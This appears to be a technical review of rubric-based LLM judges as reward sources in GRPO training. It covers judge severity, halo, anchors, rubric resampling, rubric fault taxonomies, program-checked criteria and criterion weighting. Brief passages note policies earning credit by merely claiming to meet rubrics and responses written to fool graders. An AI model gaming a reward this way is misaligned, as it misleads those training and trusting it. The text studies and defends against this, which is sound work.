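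Asking the questions in reverse order made most of the nine models more severe, significantly so for four of them. It cut the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two adjacent answers by almost half.

### What GRPO cancels

As noted earlier, GRPO's advantages stay the same if a judge's severity changes every reward in a rollout group from $r_i$ to $a+br_i$, with $b$ positive. With $\bar r$ as the group's mean and $s$ as its standard deviation, the reason is that

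$$\frac{(a+br_i)-(a+b\bar r)}{bs}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the constant shift $a$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale factor $b$. *Shop-R1* (2025) uses the same proof to show that giving a failure a negative reward has the same effect as giving it zero. According to a proposition in *ViRA* (2026), $a$ and $b$ can differ from one group to the next. A judge can therefore be harsher on chemistry questions than on medical ones without distorting the comparisons within either.

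On two of Sunkavalli's four English essay sets, judges compressed the scale, so strong essays lost more points than weak ones. They did not compress it on the third set, and they stretched it on the fourth. Uniform compression is harmless in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. Some variants skip this division, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, and under those variants a prompt on which the judge compresses scores has less influence on the policy.

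Errors that affect only one response don't cancel. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same rollout groups twice with the same judge. A change in one response's score altered the advantages of the whole group, and for some groups the two sets of scores would have pushed the policy in opposing directions.

### Why a strict yes-or-no judge still changes the policy

The many-facet Rasch model places judge severity on the log-odds scale, but the reward is a sum of pass/fail verdicts. A change in severity moves the pass mark for each verdict, which affects some responses' rewards more than others.

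If two responses have qualities 3 and 0 and a criterion has difficulty 0, a judge of severity 0 marks the criterion as met 95% of the time for the better response and 50% for the other, a gap of 0.45. A judge who is one logit stricter marks it as met 88% and 27% of the time. The gap widens to 0.61 because the better response is far enough above the criterion's difficulty that the stricter judge lowers its rate only a little. If both responses had been weak, the gap would have narrowed.

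GRPO would cancel even this change in a group of two responses, because dividing by the standard deviation always produces advantages of 1 and −1, but it does not cancel it in a larger group. Suppose a rubric has many equally weighted criteria of difficulty 0, so each response's reward is close to its pass rate. The table shows the pass rates and advantages of four responses under three judges.

| Quality of the response | Lenient judge (severity −2) | Neutral judge (0) | Strict judge (+2) |
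|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99, advantage 1.04 | 0.95, advantage 1.33 | 0.73, advantage 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.95, advantage 0.63 | 0.73, advantage 0.46 | 0.27, advantage −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.88, advantage −0.09 | 0.50, advantage −0.44 | 0.12, advantage −0.65 |
| −1 | 0.73, advantage −1.59 | 0.27, advantage −1.35 | 0.05, advantage −0.92 |

All three judges rank the responses in the same order, but the lenient judge mainly separates the worst response from the rest, while the strict judge mainly separates the best. Training makes the second-best response more likely under the lenient and neutral judges and slightly less likely under the strict one. A two-logit difference in severity is plausible, since Sunkavalli's judges spanned 2.72 logits on the ENEM essays, although a logit in essay grading may not correspond to a logit on a medical rubric.

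The right level of severity depends on both the policy and the criteria, because a strict judge with easy criteria gives the same verdicts as a lenient judge with hard ones. As the policy improves, its responses score further above the pass mark, so a judge that distinguished well between them at the start may later pass nearly all of them.

Severity also determines how often all the responses receive the same reward, in which case GRPO has nothing to learn from. If a single criterion decides the reward, the lenient judge gives all four responses in the table the same verdict 61% of the time, the neutral judge 10% and the strict judge 17%.

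Such ties are common in real training runs. *RuACT* (2026) counts them for a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues. In 36% of cases, every response in the group satisfied the criterion, and in another 25%, none did. A stricter judge would make some of the cases where every response passed informative again, but would also create more cases where none passed. In a run that *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes, all eight responses received full credit in 41% of groups late in training, partly because the judge gave credit to responses that merely claimed to satisfy the rubric.

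A judge can be accurate on a fixed test and still produce too many ties. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several judges on science prompts. An 8-billion-parameter judge did well on the fixed test, but late in training it gave nearly constant rewards within each of the eight rollout groups examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge kept more variation in its rewards and produced the strongest policy. Eight groups is a small sample, and the judges differed in other ways too, but the result fits the calculation above.

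### Where severity counts in full

GRPO protects against a judge's severity only if that judge grades the whole group in the same way. This protection fails if different judges grade different responses, as can happen when a service sends some calls to a second model because the first is busy. On the ENEM essays, the standard deviation of quality among essays on the same prompt was 117 points, but the most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart. If those two judges each graded half a group, their difference in severity would add a variance of about 12,000, almost as much as the 13,716 from differences in essay quality. The policy would learn largely from which judge each response happened to get. A panel in which every judge grades every response avoids this, because the panel's average severity is the same for the whole group.

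Replacing the judge during a run causes less trouble if the switch happens between groups. The shift in severity cancels, but the new judge may separate responses differently, as in the table. The developer's records also become misleading. If a provider had upgraded Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in the middle of a run on ENEM essays, the average reward would have dropped by 133 points even if the policy hadn't changed. Algorithms such as PPO have a further problem because their critic learned to predict the old judge's scores. After a switch to a stricter judge, nearly every response would score below the critic's prediction until the critic adapted.

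A judge whose severity varies by criterion can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria. The first response meets them 88% and 27% of the time, and the second meets them 50% and 73% of the time, so the second has the higher expected total, 1.23 to 1.15. If the judge becomes two logits stricter on the second criterion only, the pass rates on that criterion fall to 5% and 27%, and the first response leads by 0.93 to 0.77. *MO-GRPO* (2025) includes a general proof that rescaling one part of a summed reward can reverse GRPO's preference. Its method standardises each part separately before adding them, which removes all differences in scale, including any that the rubric's author intended.

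Decisions based on absolute thresholds change with the judge's severity. A developer might keep only responses with a reward above 0.8 for further training, discard prompts that look too easy, stop the run once the average reward reaches a target, or require a minimum score on a mandatory criterion. Sunkavalli tested a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM essays with a particularly strict judge, Nova Lite. In the whole set, 56% of essays passed on the human scores but failed with this judge.

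### Does the choice of judge change the trained policy?

Liu and colleagues trained policies with five different judges, using the same rubrics. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The best and worst policies therefore differed by about as much as the worst improved on the untrained model. Their confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs with the same judge.

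*QUBRIC* (2026), by contrast, reports that three judges of different sizes, including a version of Claude Sonnet, trained policies of similar quality. The largest Qwen judge produced somewhat fewer groups in which every response passed or every response failed. The Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and more answers from the policy trained with it hit the length limit.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges differed in their preferences about length. In a test that cut responses off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS 120B reached the limit, compared with 16% from the policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 4% from the untrained model. GRPO can't cancel these preferences, and they could explain the differences between the trained policies as well as overall severity could. Neither experiment varied severity alone, for instance by giving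 one judge stricter and more lenient instructions, so the size of severity's effect on a trained policy is still unknown.

### Halo

Severity concerns the level of a judge's scores. Halo occurs when one impression of a response influences its scores on different criteria, so that those scores correlate more strongly. In the fever example, response B met every criterion except the one for advising urgent care. If the judge's good impression of B led it to credit the missing advice too, B's reward would rise from 0.72 to 1.00, overtaking C's.

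Halo can also make a rubric look more reliable than it is, because it raises KR-20.

Sunkavalli measured halo by predicting each essay's five sub-scores from its overall quality and each judge's severity, then checking whether the remaining deviations were correlated. The planned comparison suggested that LLM judges had somewhat more halo than trained human raters, but it compared judges of Portuguese essays with people who had scored English essays on other criteria. When a later check had both score the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed. On the first essay set, the judges' median correlation was 0.19, while the human raters' were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' was 0.37, while the human raters' were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the estimates change a lot depending on how they are calculated.

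The simplest remedy for halo is to judge each criterion in a separate call, so the judge doesn't see its verdicts on the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main procedure and cites research on halo in human ratings going back to 1920. Sunkavalli tried it with six inexpensive judges on 125 essays. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Some halo remained, perhaps because the judge still reads the whole response each time.

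Grading each criterion in a separate call would take 120 calls per rollout group instead of 16, given the 16 responses and average of 7.5 criteria that Gunjal and colleagues used. It may also do little to change severity, since Sachdeva and Boudol found that their models were about as severe when asked the questions one at a time as when asked them together.

### Anchor responses and fixed versions

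Exam boards correct for severity with anchor responses, which trusted raters have already scored. The judge scores the same responses, and the difference between the two averages is used to correct all the judge's other scores. Sunkavalli tested this on ENEM essays not used as anchors. Without correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Matching the spread of the scores as well as their average reduced it to 154.

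Most of the error remained because judges still disagreed with the human scores about which essays were better. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found the same when they fitted many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Even after correcting for severity, the correlation between quality estimates from 17 small judges and those from human raters was only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when they used only the seven larger judges and the expert raters.

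Subtracting a constant from a single judge's scores has no effect in GRPO, because the algorithm already subtracts the group's average. Anchors are useful when different judges score responses in the same group, when a new version of a judge replaces the old one, or when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. With Nova Lite and the 600-point pass mark, using 100 anchors reduced the share of essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but 16% then wrongly passed. For yes-or-no criteria, a developer can compare how often the judge and the experts mark each criterion as met on the anchors, and rewrite the instructions for criteria where the rates differ.

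The anchors have to be graded by exactly the same procedure as the training responses, because changing the prompt can change how strict a judge is. Rewording the English instructions considerably changed how Sunkavalli's judges ranked in strictness, though rewording the Portuguese ones barely did. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores also made some judges stricter and others more lenient.

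Keeping the same version of the judge throughout a run prevents drift. This is easiest with an open-weight model that the developer runs on its own machines. If another company hosts the judge, the developer can re-score the anchors at intervals to check for drift. A set of 20 essays detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes but missed the smallest, a 19-point shift, which would have taken about 100 essays to detect. Anchoring each version separately on 100 essays removed, on average, the false 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and the remaining error was at most about 13 points in 95% of trials.

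## Would a different rubric rank the responses the same way?

A judge that never made a mistake could still rank the responses differently if someone else had written the rubric. The five criteria for the feverish baby are one selection from the many requirements a good answer should meet. Suppose a second author keeps the criteria on urgent care, comfort advice and waiting (C1, C4 and C5), but replaces C2 and C3 with two other Important criteria: the response says where to take the baby, and it puts the most urgent advice first. Response A meets both, C meets only the first, and B and D meet neither.

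| Response | Reward, first rubric | Advantage | Reward, second rubric | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.28 | −1.41 | 0.08 | −1.32 |

Changing the rubric moves Response A from third place to first, so training makes it more likely instead of less. Both rubrics are defensible, and every verdict is correct.

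Test theory treats the questions in an exam as a sample of all the questions the examiners could have asked. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics for code. It defines a task's "requirement population" as all the requirements of the task that a reader can check without running the code. A rubric is a sample from this population. Its score can be wrong because the rubric omits requirements or includes ones that don't belong (sampling error), or because the judge gives wrong verdicts (rating error).

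Checking only the judge can't reveal sampling error in the choice of criteria. When an expert and a judge mark the same responses, or one judge marks them twice, both sets of marks use the same criteria and so miss whatever the rubric's author left out. A generalizability study that keeps the rubric fixed can't detect this error either.

### Regenerating the rubric

Few researchers have compared the rankings that several rubrics produce for the same prompt. The most direct test is by Gerek and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three independent rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.4 then marked patches (proposed code changes). They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the two fever rubrics, tau is 0.33.

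| What changed | Kendall's tau between rankings of four patches | Average standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge marked again with the same rubric | 0.96 | 0.020 |
| The same model wrote a new rubric | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.081 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.96 means that one pair in 50 changes order, while 0.74 means that about one pair in eight does. A developer who only reran the judge would have missed most of the variation.

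Rankings might be less stable in a real rollout group. The four patches included the lowest-scoring, median and highest-scoring submissions, which are easier to tell apart than several responses from one policy. The same model wrote all three rubrics from the same instructions, and rubrics from different authors would probably produce rankings that differ more.

The three sets of rubrics were nevertheless about equally good on average. With each set, a patch that passed the software's tests had a 0.82 to 0.84 chance of scoring higher than one that failed. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) found similar stability in a ranking of 14 systems that reorder search results. It combined 16 rubrics with five judge prompts, and as long as the rubric still measured relevance, the ranking's tau with the original was at least 0.89. But that ranking averages results over many searches, whereas GRPO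 compares responses to one prompt. *GenRubric* (2026) uses a test closer to training. It scores the same eight responses with a generated rubric and an expert's, then correlates the two rankings.

Shortening a rubric also changes the rewards. Yazdani and colleagues had the judge mark only a random subset of each rubric's criteria. They could leave out only about a tenth of the criteria before the average correlation with the full rubric's advantages fell below 0.95. Training on a random half of the criteria raised the policy's average score from 70.0 to 71.4, while training on full rubrics raised it to 73.8. Halving the criteria therefore removed more than half of the gain, though each figure comes from a single training run.

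According to test theory, a longer rubric should be more reliable because sampling errors partly cancel over many criteria. But when Gerek and colleagues compared sets of rubrics averaging 10, 12 and 23 criteria on 44 tasks from one software project, all three sets separated passing patches from failing ones about equally well. One possible reason is that the added criteria overlapped with the others. Yazdani and colleagues found that verdicts on similarly worded criteria were often related even after accounting for the response's overall quality. Such criteria add less information than the same number of unrelated criteria would.

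### Rubrics from three models and a human-revised reference

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training AI agents to use tools safely, compared rubrics on 200 training tasks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B each wrote a rubric for every task. For the human reference, people revised GPT-5.1's rubrics to correct ambiguous, illogical or overly permissive criteria. Programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused, so nearly all the differences in score come from the rubrics and not from a judge.

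The policy attempted each task eight times. Loye and colleagues averaged the eight scores under each rubric and then measured how far apart the averages were:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar s_i^{\,m}-\bar s_i^{\,h}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $\bar s_i^{\,m}$ is the average score on task $i$ under the model's rubric, and $\bar s_i^{\,h}$ is the average under the human-revised one. They calculated this mean absolute error for each type of task and weighted the results by the number of tasks. They compared every pair among five repeated generations of rubrics from GPT-5.1 in the same way.

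| Rubrics compared | Harmful tasks | Sensitive tasks | Benign tasks | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human-revised | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and human-revised | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3.5-397B and human-revised | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 again | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.120 |

Rubric scores run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.12 is 6% of the scale. Loye and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1's rubrics are stable enough for training, although asking GPT-5.1 for a new rubric changed the scores about as much as human revision did. The two changes may still have different effects, because the human revisions mostly made the rubrics stricter. Rubrics agreed most on harmful tasks, where the agent should usually refuse, and less on sensitive tasks, where it has to help without causing harm.

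This error measure can't detect a change in ranking because it averages the eight attempts first. If one rubric gives two responses 0.2 and 0.8 and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2, both averages are 0.5, so the error is zero even though the ranking has reversed. The measure also counts a uniform shift in scores as error, although GRPO cancels such a shift.

### Training on human and synthetic rubrics

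Gunjal and colleagues tested whether the source of the rubrics affects the trained policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and used physicians' rubrics to evaluate it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
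| Rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |

The 1.1-point gap between the first two rows is too small to show that either source is better. Elsewhere in the paper, a policy trained on reference-based rubrics in what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2%, so similar runs can differ by more than 1.1 points.

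Similar training results don't show that the human and synthetic rubrics ranked responses the same way. Suppose two rubrics each have a reliability of 0.60 and their errors are independent. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the rubrics rank about 30% of response pairs in opposite orders. Both rubrics' scores still correlate equally with quality, so training on either rubric over thousands of prompts should produce about equally good policies. The test score is also an average, so two policies can both score 35% by meeting different criteria.

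Errors that recur across prompts are more damaging. If a rubric writer without a reference answer regularly overlooks the same kind of requirement, adding more prompts won't help. Such omissions may explain why rubrics written without reference answers led to a lower score. A stronger writer seems to make up for part of the loss. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.1% to 32.7% for five other models' rubrics.

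### What makes a criterion unreliable

A criterion is unreliable when competent judges can read it differently or need information that it doesn't provide. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes these and other faults in a taxonomy called RIFT. The taxonomy is based on 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, and 255 expert annotations. In the first of four rounds, three experts wrote free-form critiques of each rubric, and GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into candidate types of failure. The experts revised these types and applied them to new rubrics, repeating both steps until new rubrics led to no substantive changes.

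The table lists the nine types with examples for the fever prompt. RIFT classifies the first three as reliability problems and the other six as content validity problems.

| Type of failure | Example for the fever prompt |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives clear and appropriate advice" |
| Ungrounded verification | "All medical facts are correct", with no list of facts to check |
| Non-atomic (compound) | "Urges urgent care, explains why and lists danger signs" |
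| Missing criteria | No criterion mentions medicines, so advice to give aspirin costs nothing |
| Rigid | "Uses the words 'emergency department'" |
| Redundant | "Says to seek care now" and "Recommends immediate medical attention" |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten danger signs" |
| Misaligned | "Cites three journal articles" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Comfort advice counts for more than urgent care |

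The compound criterion is hard to apply to response A, which urges urgent care but doesn't explain why or list danger signs. One judge might accept the response because it includes the most important part, while another might reject it because two parts are missing. Splitting the criterion into three lets both judges record which parts are present.

A criterion can still be vague after it is split, though. "Lists danger signs" is already a single requirement, but the two judges in the earlier example disagreed about whether response C's list was long enough. A better version would be "Names at least two danger signs, such as trouble breathing, refusing feeds or being hard to wake." This specifies how many signs are enough, and "such as" allows other correct answers. Without those two words, a judge could reject a response that names two other, equally serious signs.

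Rigid criteria are hard to avoid even when the instructions forbid them. Gerek and colleagues told their rubric writer to accept any correct solution, but among patches that passed the tests, those resembling the developers' fix still scored higher. The difference was largest on criteria about which parts of the code to change.

Aich and colleagues tested whether automatic checks could identify these faults by damaging 60 human-written rubrics to produce 720 faulty versions. They calculated 17 measures of quality for each version, such as how essential simulated experts considered the criteria. At the main level of damage, a simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify which of eight faults they had introduced, with 75.0% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 read the damaged rubric instead and was 56.7% accurate. The comparison favours the classifier because it used differences from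 the undamaged original, which Claude didn't see and a developer with a new rubric wouldn't have.

Merging criteria into compound ones raised the rubrics' average relevance score, because a longer criterion touches on more of the task, so a developer who selects rubrics by average relevance would tend to choose ones with compound criteria. The experiment didn't score any responses, so it doesn't show how much each fault changes their ranking.

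### Fixing the rubric and requiring evidence

Judges can also interpret the same rubric differently from one response to the next. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a procedure called Rulers:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a detailed checklist with rules for evidence. The system saves the checklist with a digital fingerprint and uses it unchanged for every response.
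2. The judge marks each point as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the response. Where possible, a program checks that the evidence follows the rules.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 human-scored examples, converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

Requiring the judge to quote evidence could prevent some of the false accepts that Zhu observed, because the judge can't quote a statement that is missing from the response. A program can reject invented quotations, but it may not detect real ones that are irrelevant.

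Hong and colleagues tested Rulers on two sets of essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable when they reversed the order of the criteria or paraphrased them. Removing the fixed checklist lowered QWK by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the dataset, and removing the evidence requirement instead lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but QWK dropped in all eight comparisons. As with the training results, similar agreement with human scores doesn't prove that the rankings stayed the same.

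A fixed checklist repeats the same sampling error every time it is used. Hong and colleagues note that the model might write a different checklist on another attempt, and that the checklist can inherit flaws from a vague or incomplete source rubric. Rubrics for training are usually fixed, so an omission affects the reward every time the prompt comes up.

Averaging rewards from three independently written rubrics would reduce this error, just as averaging over several judges reduces independent judging errors. Judging would cost about three times as much, and anything all three rubrics omitted would still go unscored.

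### Sending checkable criteria to a program

For some criteria, a program can replace part of the judge's work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this approach, called RLR3, to train a model that answers questions about images. If a criterion asks for a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. If the criterion requires interpretation, a judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit. Programs check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train and test the grading model.

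The extractor can't copy the correct value because it doesn't see it. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, so they can't work out the answer themselves. Yu and colleagues also forbid rubric writers to have the extractor return a judgment as if it were a value. If the extractor first decided whether a response "correctly describes the man in the red hat" and the program then checked for the word "true", the language model would still be making the judgment.

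To test these safeguards, Yu and colleagues created 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often the grading system wrongly gave them credit. They also measured its accuracy on ordinary responses.

| | Full system | No program check | Correct values visible | Image visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on ordinary responses** | 95.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| **False positives:** no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% | 14.1% |
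| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% | 18.7% |

Removing the program check appears harmless on ordinary responses, but it raises false positives by nearly a third on responses without a final answer. These responses often mention the correct answer in their reasoning without choosing it, so a lenient grader can easily give them credit. With 250 responses of each kind, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

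A criterion can remain easy to exploit even when a program makes the final comparison, because the extractor can still make mistakes. On responses written to fool the grader, the full system wrongly gave credit on 21.4% of program-checked criteria and 13.7% of judge-marked criteria. The two groups contain different criteria, so this difference doesn't show that judges are safer.

Using a program to check criteria doesn't correct a poor choice of them. In the RUBAS comparison, scores varied from one generated rubric to the next even though programs checked nearly everything. Yu and colleagues address sampling error by having several models propose criteria independently, then merging the proposals into one rubric. They still consider rubric quality a possible bottleneck, especially when the rubric leaves out intermediate steps of perception or reasoning.

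## Do the assigned weights decide how much each criterion counts?

The fever rubric gives its largest weight, 1.0 out of 3.6, to urging urgent care. But two criteria with smaller weights, explaining why the baby's age matters and avoiding wait-and-see advice, have more influence on the four rewards. Measurement specialists call the number assigned to a component its nominal weight, and its share of the variance in the total scores its effective weight.

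In school grades, too, a component's assigned weight can differ from its actual influence. Suppose an essay and an exam each count for half of a course grade, but the teacher gives nearly every essay between 70 and 74 while exam marks run from 40 to 90. The exam then determines almost the entire ranking of students.

### Nominal and effective weights

If $T=\sum_j w_jc_j$ is a response's total before division by 3.6, the effective weight of criterion $j$ is

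$$e_j=\frac{w_j\operatorname{Cov}(c_j,T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

The covariance is positive when responses that meet the criterion tend to have higher totals than those that don't. The effective weights always add up to 1. For the four responses to the fever prompt, the variance of the totals is 0.725, which gives these shares:

| Criterion | Responses that meet it | Nominal share | Covariance with total | Effective share |
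|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: urgent care (Essential) | A, C | 28% | 0.200 | 28% |
| C2: why age matters (Important) | B, C | 19% | 0.375 | 36% |
| C3: danger signs (Important) | B, C, D | 19% | 0.075 | 7% |
| C4: comfort advice (Optional) | B, D | 8% | −0.200 | −8% |
| C5: avoids waiting (Pitfall) | A, B, C | 25% | 0.300 | 37% |

C2 and C3 have the same nominal weight, but C2 has five times the influence. The two best responses explain why age matters, while the worst response, D, lists danger signs. C4 has a negative share because the two responses with comfort advice have lower totals on average than the two without it. Giving C4 more weight would at first bring the rewards closer together.

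If all four responses had urged urgent care, C1 would have an effective weight of zero, whether its nominal weight was 1 or 100.

Doubling the weight of C1 to 2.0 raises its nominal share to 43% and its effective share to 65%, because the totals now follow C1 more closely. A redundant criterion has the same effect without anyone choosing a higher weight. If C1 kept its weight of 1.0 and the rubric also contained "Recommends immediate medical attention", with the same weight and verdicts, the two criteria together would have an effective share of 65%.

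Developers can calculate these shares from the verdicts a training run already produces. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to the same variance, so averaging the shares over many groups shows roughly how much of the training signal comes from, say, Essential criteria.

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of responses from two models to 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some about images. A criterion's assigned weight had essentially no correlation with how much its verdicts varied within a group. Around half of the criteria with the highest weights received the same verdict for every response.

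Tyagi and colleagues calculate that 45% to 51% of the "training pressure", meaning the share of assigned weight, goes to criteria that cannot move the policy. This sounds more wasteful than it is. A criterion that gives every response in the group the same score cancels out in GRPO. Its weight still enlarges the denominator of the reward formula, but *RuACT* points out that this shrinks the differences between rewards and their standard deviation alike, so the remaining criteria determine the whole training signal. However, the rubric's author loses control over the balance between criteria, because the ones that split the group may not be the ones with high weights.

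### When equal weights do just as well

Psychologists found in the 1970s that precise weights often matter little for prediction. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that, under very general conditions, equal weights can replace multiple regression weights with almost no loss of accuracy. Equal weights are also more robust, because weights fitted to one sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. Dawes (1979) reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even equal weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinicians' intuition does.

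A short calculation shows why. Suppose that $K$ criteria have equal variances, every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, and $V$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The correlation between the weighted total and a simple count is then

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{(1-\rho)V^2}{1+(K-1)\rho}}}$$

The five fever weights range from 0.3 to 1.0, and $V$ is one third. If the criteria are uncorrelated, $r$ is 0.95, and if $\rho$ is 0.3, $r$ is 0.98. Over a large set of responses, the weighted reward would be hard to distinguish from a count of criteria met.

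The result depends on conditions that a rubric can fail to meet. Dawes specifies in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that every component has to point in the right direction. The chemistry rubric that assigned −1 to a virtue would break this condition. The components also shouldn't be strongly negatively correlated. In the fever example they are, because the responses that recommend urgent care are exactly the ones without comfort advice.

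With equal weights, B and C would each score 4 out of 5, and A and D would each score 2. These totals still correlate at 0.88 with the weighted ones, but A, which sends the parent to urgent care, would get the same reward as D, which recommends waiting. A high correlation over many responses is the right standard for predicting an outcome on average, but it is too weak for a criterion meant to separate two particular kinds of response.

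Unequal weights do reduce reliability slightly. If each verdict contains independent noise of the same size, a weighted average of criteria is as noisy as a plain average of $(\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$ criteria. For the fever rubric, that is 4.5 criteria instead of 5, a small loss that is worth accepting to keep A ahead of D.

### How the judge changes a criterion's weight

A criterion's influence also depends on how sharply the judge separates responses that meet it from those that don't. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this separation the reward gain:

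$$\Delta_k=\operatorname{E}[D_k\mid Y_k=1]-\operatorname{E}[D_k\mid Y_k=0]$$

$D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion $k$, and $Y_k$ is the gold verdict. In the average reward, criterion $k$ has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$, where $w_k$ is its assigned weight.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a judge's gain on a criterion is the share of responses meeting it that get credit minus the share of responses failing it that get credit. Zhu's judge had a gain of about 0.90 (99.9% minus 10.4%). Mistral-7B, a weak judge that Fan and colleagues tested, averaged 0.71. If a judge's gain is 0.5 on an Essential criterion weighted 1.0 and 0.9 on an Important criterion weighted 0.7, the effective weights are 0.5 and 0.63, so the Important criterion counts for more.

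Fan and colleagues mostly study continuous scores. They subtract the judge's log-probability of answering "no" from its log-probability of answering "yes", so the scores can differ greatly in scale from one criterion to another. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, the difference between the rewards of responses $i$ and $j$ splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{criteria met}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{unequal gains}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

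$S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ truly meets, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far a score lies from the judge's usual score for responses with the same gold verdict.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 35, 10 and 15, averaging 20. Response A meets the last two, and response B meets only the first. A meets one more criterion than B, which at the average gain would put it ahead by 20/3, or 6.7 points. The unequal gains lower A's lead by 10 points, so A loses by 3.3 points even if there is no residual error. On PointRubric, a dataset with gold verdicts, Mistral-7B's scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when the unequal gains favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

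Fan and colleagues used the gold verdicts to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, and the rankings got worse. The share of groups in the fully correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a second dataset. Rescaling divides a criterion's scores by its gain, so it magnifies errors most on the criteria that the judge can barely assess. A low gain is partly a sign of unreliable judging, so leaving the scores unscaled gives unreliable criteria less influence.

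Their own remedy is to clip extreme scores:

1. Pool all the judge's scores for the group, over every response and criterion.
2. Split them into a low and a high cluster, and find the median of each.
3. Replace any score below the lower median with that median, and any score above the upper median with the upper one.
4. Average the clipped scores.

With clipping, no single criterion can move two responses further apart than the distance between the medians, divided by the number of criteria. Clipping raised the share of fully correct groups with Mistral-7B to 77.2% on the first dataset and 16.1% on the second. Replacing Mistral-7B with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B raised the share on the second dataset far more, from 14.9% to 37.0% without clipping and to 42.1% with it.

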